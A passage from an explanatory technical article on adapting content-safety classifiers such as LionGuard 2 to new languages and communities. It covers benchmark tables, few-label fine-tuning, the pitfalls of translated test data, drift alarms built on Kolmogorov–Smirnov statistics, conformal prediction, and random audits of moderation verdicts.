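| RabakBench | 88.1 / 69.6 | 87.8 / 69.7 | 78.4 / 74.0 | 66.6 / 73.4 |
| SGHateCheck | 98.8 / 89.6 | 92.1 / 79.1 | 97.4 / 89.3 | 64.5 / 75.3 |
| A third local benchmark | 99.7 / 94.7 | 98.2 / 90.8 | 99.2 / 92.0 | 71.5 / 87.6 |

(Another table in the paper swaps LionGuard 2's Malay and Chinese scores on RabakBench. It leads in both languages either way.)

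The Malay and Chinese results are impressive because the training data contained almost no text in either language except words mixed into Singlish. The embedding model must already represent similar insults similarly across languages. It does this less well for Tamil, where LionGuard 2 lost on all three benchmarks. Tamil was the weakest of the four languages for all five of the other embedding models the developers tried. The choice of embedding model also had a large effect on Singlish, where the alternatives scored between 45 and 64 on RabakBench.

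These comparisons are weak evidence on whether small classifiers beat large ones, because only LionGuard had been trained on Singaporean data. The other systems also ran at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which may have suited them badly. In a fairer pilot test, the developers fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on the same kind of Singlish data, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to a frozen network.

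| | F1 on the developers' test set | F1 on RabakBench (Singlish) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on OpenAI embeddings | 82.9 | 85.8 | one minute on an ordinary processor |
| Llama Guard 3 with LoRA | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours on a large graphics processor |

The fine-tuned guard model was slightly worse than the small network on one test and four points better on the other. The small network's main advantage is that a government team can retrain it whenever slang or policy changes. But the team depends on OpenAI, because any change to its embedding model would require retraining and new tests.

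### How few labels can be enough

A developer with a working classifier may need far fewer than 26,000 new texts. In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024) collected 28,000 tweets aimed at four groups of British public figures: male footballers, female footballers, male members of parliament (MPs) and female MPs. Annotators labelled each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on different mixtures of the groups and tested each version on all four.

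| Training tweets | Macro F1 on all four groups |
|---|---|
| 3,000 about one group | 61 to 68 |
| 6,000 about footballers, or 6,000 about MPs | 67 or 68 |
| 3,000 spread over all four groups | 70 |
| 12,000 spread over all four groups | 73 |

Variety mattered more than quantity. Training on 3,000 varied tweets gave better results than training on 6,000 tweets about only footballers or only MPs. Profession mattered more than gender. A network trained on tweets about men scored 72 on tweets about men and 72 on tweets about women, but one trained on tweets about footballers scored 65 on footballers and 58 on MPs.

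In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues took a network trained on one group and continued training it on tweets about another. Performance on the new group improved noticeably after 125 tweets in almost every pairing of groups. Training on more than 500 tweets added little in 11 of the 12 pairings.

In practice, a developer would have to label more than 125 tweets, because the researchers had searched for abuse when they built the training sets. About 36 of every 125 training tweets about male footballers were abusive. Finding that many in a random sample would mean labelling about 1,100 tweets. Some of the early gain may also come from the classifier learning the new mix of labels, since about half of tweets to MPs were critical and most tweets to footballers were positive. The groups in this study are the targets of abuse, so it doesn't show how many labels a classifier needs when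 the people writing the tweets change.

In an earlier study, *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) used even fewer new labels. They started with five examples of a new kind of violation and added the 100 most similar examples from their existing data. They then used prompt-tuning, which trains a short sequence of input vectors placed before every message and leaves the network unchanged. They therefore adjusted about 50,000 numbers instead of the 62 billion in PaLM, the Google language model they used.

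They tested this on Wikipedia comments by treating each of five labels, such as "threat" or "insult", as the new violation in turn. AUC was 0.69 to 0.78 without adaptation, at most 0.84 when they fine-tuned the whole network on the same 105 examples, and 0.86 to 0.92 with the best versions of their method. In a separate test on moral judgements, adding 100 random old examples helped very little, so the method depends on choosing similar ones. The "new" violations came from the same Wikipedia discussions as the old ones and often overlapped with them, so the method may work less well for users whose messages resemble nothing in the old data.

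### Gains on translated and synthetic tests

Developers who lack local data often translate English data. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, used Google Translate to build a corpus of about 33,000 entries in each of ten languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, on this corpus using LoRA. They report that their guard model beats CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual model, in the languages tested and also works in six related languages it wasn't trained on.

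These gains may not carry over to messages that people in India actually write. The corpus's test and training portions were translated the same way, so the model could do well by learning how Google Translate phrases an insult. Native speakers may use slang, mix in English or write in Latin script. Bramhecha and colleagues also kept the original safety labels, which become wrong if the translation removes the insult. They report that the model wrongly refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but this shows good performance only if the model also catches XSTest's harmful prompts.

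Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate their Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil. Adding the translations to the Singlish training data reduced F1 on the Tamil part of RabakBench from 51 to 23. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that GPT-4o-mini had lost the toxicity or misinterpreted the context.

Another problem with using language models to rewrite prompts is that they sometimes refuse. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* used one to reword harmful prompts and to turn them into Singlish. In the samples checked, 14% to 20% of the rewordings and 20% to 30% of the Singlish versions were refusals. A classifier tested on that data would partly be recognising refusals.

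LionGuard 2's own test set has similar weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini wrote more than half of its 13,307 texts, and the three models that labelled the training data also labelled the test data. A classifier therefore scores higher for repeating those models' mistakes than for avoiding them, which favours LionGuard because it was trained on their labels. Results on a smaller set of 391 cases from native speakers are more convincing. LionGuard led its nearest rival there by 2.4 points of F1 in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay, but its Tamil results were again mediocre. An operator choosing between classifiers should report results on native-written messages separately, even if there are only a few hundred such messages.

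### An alarm based on scores

After adapting a classifier, the operator needs to know when its users have changed again. Labels arrive slowly, but the classifier scores every message, so a common monitor compares recent scores with old ones. *Online Shift Detection* uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for this comparison.

1. The operator saves the scores of 100 messages from a period when the classifier worked well. These are the reference.
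2. The monitor keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 scores. Each new score pushes out the oldest.
3. For every possible score x, the monitor compares the share of recent scores at or below x with the share of reference scores at or below x. The statistic D is the largest difference.
4. To choose the alarm level, the operator runs the monitor on 50 streams of ordinary messages, records the highest D in each, and takes the 97th percentile of those 50 values.
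5. The monitor raises an alarm when D goes above that level.

Suppose 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 and the alarm level is 0.292, a value from one of the study's tests. New users arrive whose messages all score above 0.2. When they have sent 30 of the last 100 messages, only 63% of recent scores are below 0.2, so D is 0.90 − 0.63 = 0.27. At 33 messages, D reaches 0.297 and the alarm goes off. If the new users only ever send 10% of the messages, D stays around 0.09 and the monitor will probably never detect them.

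The study ran this monitor 800 times, with four classifiers and five kinds of changed text, including rewordings and Singlish. Every run eventually produced an alarm. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the change, and a parallel stream of unchanged messages set off no alarm. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 messages. The delay varied a lot between classifiers, so each one needs its own alarm level. For reworded prompts, the average delay was 28 messages with a fine-tuned DeBERTa network and 86 with ShieldGemma.

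An operator should expect worse results than these. Each stream switched from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a much larger change than ordinary new users would cause. In a simulation with smaller changes, the new messages had to make up 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. The false-alarm rates of 2% to 9.5% are also for streams of only 500 messages. A service with a million messages a day has 2,000 such streams, so it would have 40 to 190 false alarms a day unless the operator set the alarm level for a much longer period.

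Harmless variety in the traffic can also trigger the alarm. When ordinary traffic included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on that mixture lowered it to 2.6%. An alarm therefore means only that the scores have changed, so the operator still has to label some messages to find out whether errors have increased.

#### Why concept shift can go unnoticed

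D doesn't change if people send the same messages and only the correct labels change, as when old slang takes on a new meaning. The number of wrong flags could then triple without setting off an alarm.

Abuse in a language the classifier doesn't recognise can go unnoticed because it may score as low as harmless text. If one group's scores rise while another's fall by a similar amount, the changes can cancel out in the combined scores. Monitoring each group separately prevents this.

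#### Conformal adaptation after an alarm

The same study tested an automatic response to alarms called conformal prediction, which sends uncertain cases to people. The operator takes old labelled messages and records the probability the classifier gave to the wrong label for each. If that probability is at most 0.6 for 90% of them, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.4 for each new message. A message with a 0.8 probability of harm gets only the label "harmful", while one with a 0.55 probability gets both labels and goes to a reviewer. As long as new messages resemble the old ones, the labels kept include the correct one about 90% of the time, a percentage called coverage.

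In the study, coverage fell sharply on reworded harmful prompts, from 91% to about 40% for DeBERTa and from 89% to about 18% for Llama Guard 3. Giving more weight to old messages that resembled the reworded prompts raised DeBERTa's coverage to 79%, but the other three classifiers gained at most 1.5 points.

The system calculated the weights by training a logistic regression to tell old messages from new ones using their embeddings, which had between 768 and 4,096 numbers each. With that many numbers and only a few hundred messages, the regression separated the two groups perfectly. Every old message therefore scored as completely unlike the new ones and got the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers mostly fixed this in a test on real jailbreak prompts, where Llama Guard's coverage rose from 56% to 89%.

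The test was harder than most real cases, because all the old messages were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how a classifier scores harmful ones. The successes are also uncertain, because the study didn't measure how often the system kept both labels. A system that always kept both would have perfect coverage but send every message to a reviewer.

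### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

An alarm based on scores doesn't identify which messages the classifier got wrong. Sandoval and Topcu's probes estimate whether it got each message wrong, and their monitor raises an alarm when the estimates suggest that more verdicts are wrong than usual. In tests where a new category of harm gradually became more common, the monitor always raised an alarm, typically when that category reached 11.5% of traffic. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on plain scores also caught every case, typically at 13.4%, and had no false alarms in 90 streams of ordinary traffic, compared with 14 for the probe monitor. An operator who only wants an alarm could reasonably use the simpler Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor.

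Repeated updates can also make a monitor less sensitive. After each repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the new harm to the reference traffic, so the monitor treated it as normal. In two of five longer trials, the monitor then raised no alarm for a later category of harm.

Probes require access to the classifier's activations, which commercial services rarely provide. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) studies this situation at Microsoft, where contracts can also forbid staff from reading customers' messages. In its system, a separate model receives the message and the classifier's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. The paper tests the system on three guard models and 13 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time.

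| Guard model | Verdicts that were correct | Verdicts that GPT-5.4 judged accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% |

(The last column gives the best of three ways of instructing GPT-5.4, each with ten labelled examples.)

Because there are only two possible labels, estimating whether the guard model's label is correct is the same as classifying the message again. If the guard model returns "safe" and the second model estimates a 30% chance that this is correct, it is estimating a 70% chance that the message is harmful. CorrectGuard is therefore best understood as a second classification by a much larger model. If both models misread a community's slang, the second will rate the first one's wrong labels as correct.

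The models' confidence estimates were more useful for ranking verdicts than for measuring accuracy. Among the smaller models that returned probabilities, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of at least 20 percentage points. But the estimates still helped Faulkner and colleagues reduce errors. The error rate was 33% to 44% across all verdicts, and it fell to 10% when they kept only the 24% to 36% of verdicts with the highest estimates. They needed the correct labels to find the cutoff, so an operator with new users would have to label a sample first.

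### Appeals and random audits

Every automatic monitor discussed here relies on old labels to define what counts as an error, so only new judgements can reveal that the standard has changed. Appeals supply some of these judgements quickly and for free. If many successful appeals from one region involve the same word, the classifier is probably using that word as a shortcut, or the word's meaning has changed.

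Appeals are a poor way to compare communities, however. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1,000 messages in each of two communities. Users appeal 20% of these flags in the first community but only 5% in the second, because the appeal form isn't in their language. The operator receives 200 valid appeals from the first and 50 from the second, and might conclude that the classifier makes four times as many errors in the first. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about misses, since people don't appeal when their harmful messages get through. Reports from the people targeted help identify misses, but reporting habits differ between communities too.

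Random audits avoid this bias. Each month the operator could draw 100 flagged and 100 unflagged messages from each community and have members of that community judge them without knowing which ones the classifier flagged. The flagged sample would give precision to within about ten points. The unflagged sample would be much less informative, because even if it contained no harmful messages, the true share of harmful messages among unflagged ones could still be as high as 3%. After a year of samples with no harmful messages, that upper limit would fall to about 0.25%. This is still above the 0.16% of Nigerian tweets that were hateful, so the classifier could be missing all of them. For rare harms, the operator also needs test cases written by members of the community.

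An operator can use the same labels to decide which messages people should review. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) divides a small labelled sample from the new population into two parts. It uses the first to train a model that predicts when the old classifier is wrong, and the second to set a conformal cutoff. Because the second part comes from the new population, the coverage guarantee holds for that population however much the messages have changed.

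The guarantee is only an average, though. If fewer than 10% of messages are harmful, a system that always answers "harmless" has more than 90% coverage. The operator should therefore set separate cutoffs for harmful and harmless messages, and for each community if there are enough labels. A cutoff for 90% coverage needs at least nine labelled examples of each kind, because with fewer the method must keep both labels for every message. At the Nigerian rate, an operator labelling random messages would need more than 5,000 labels per community to find nine hateful ones.
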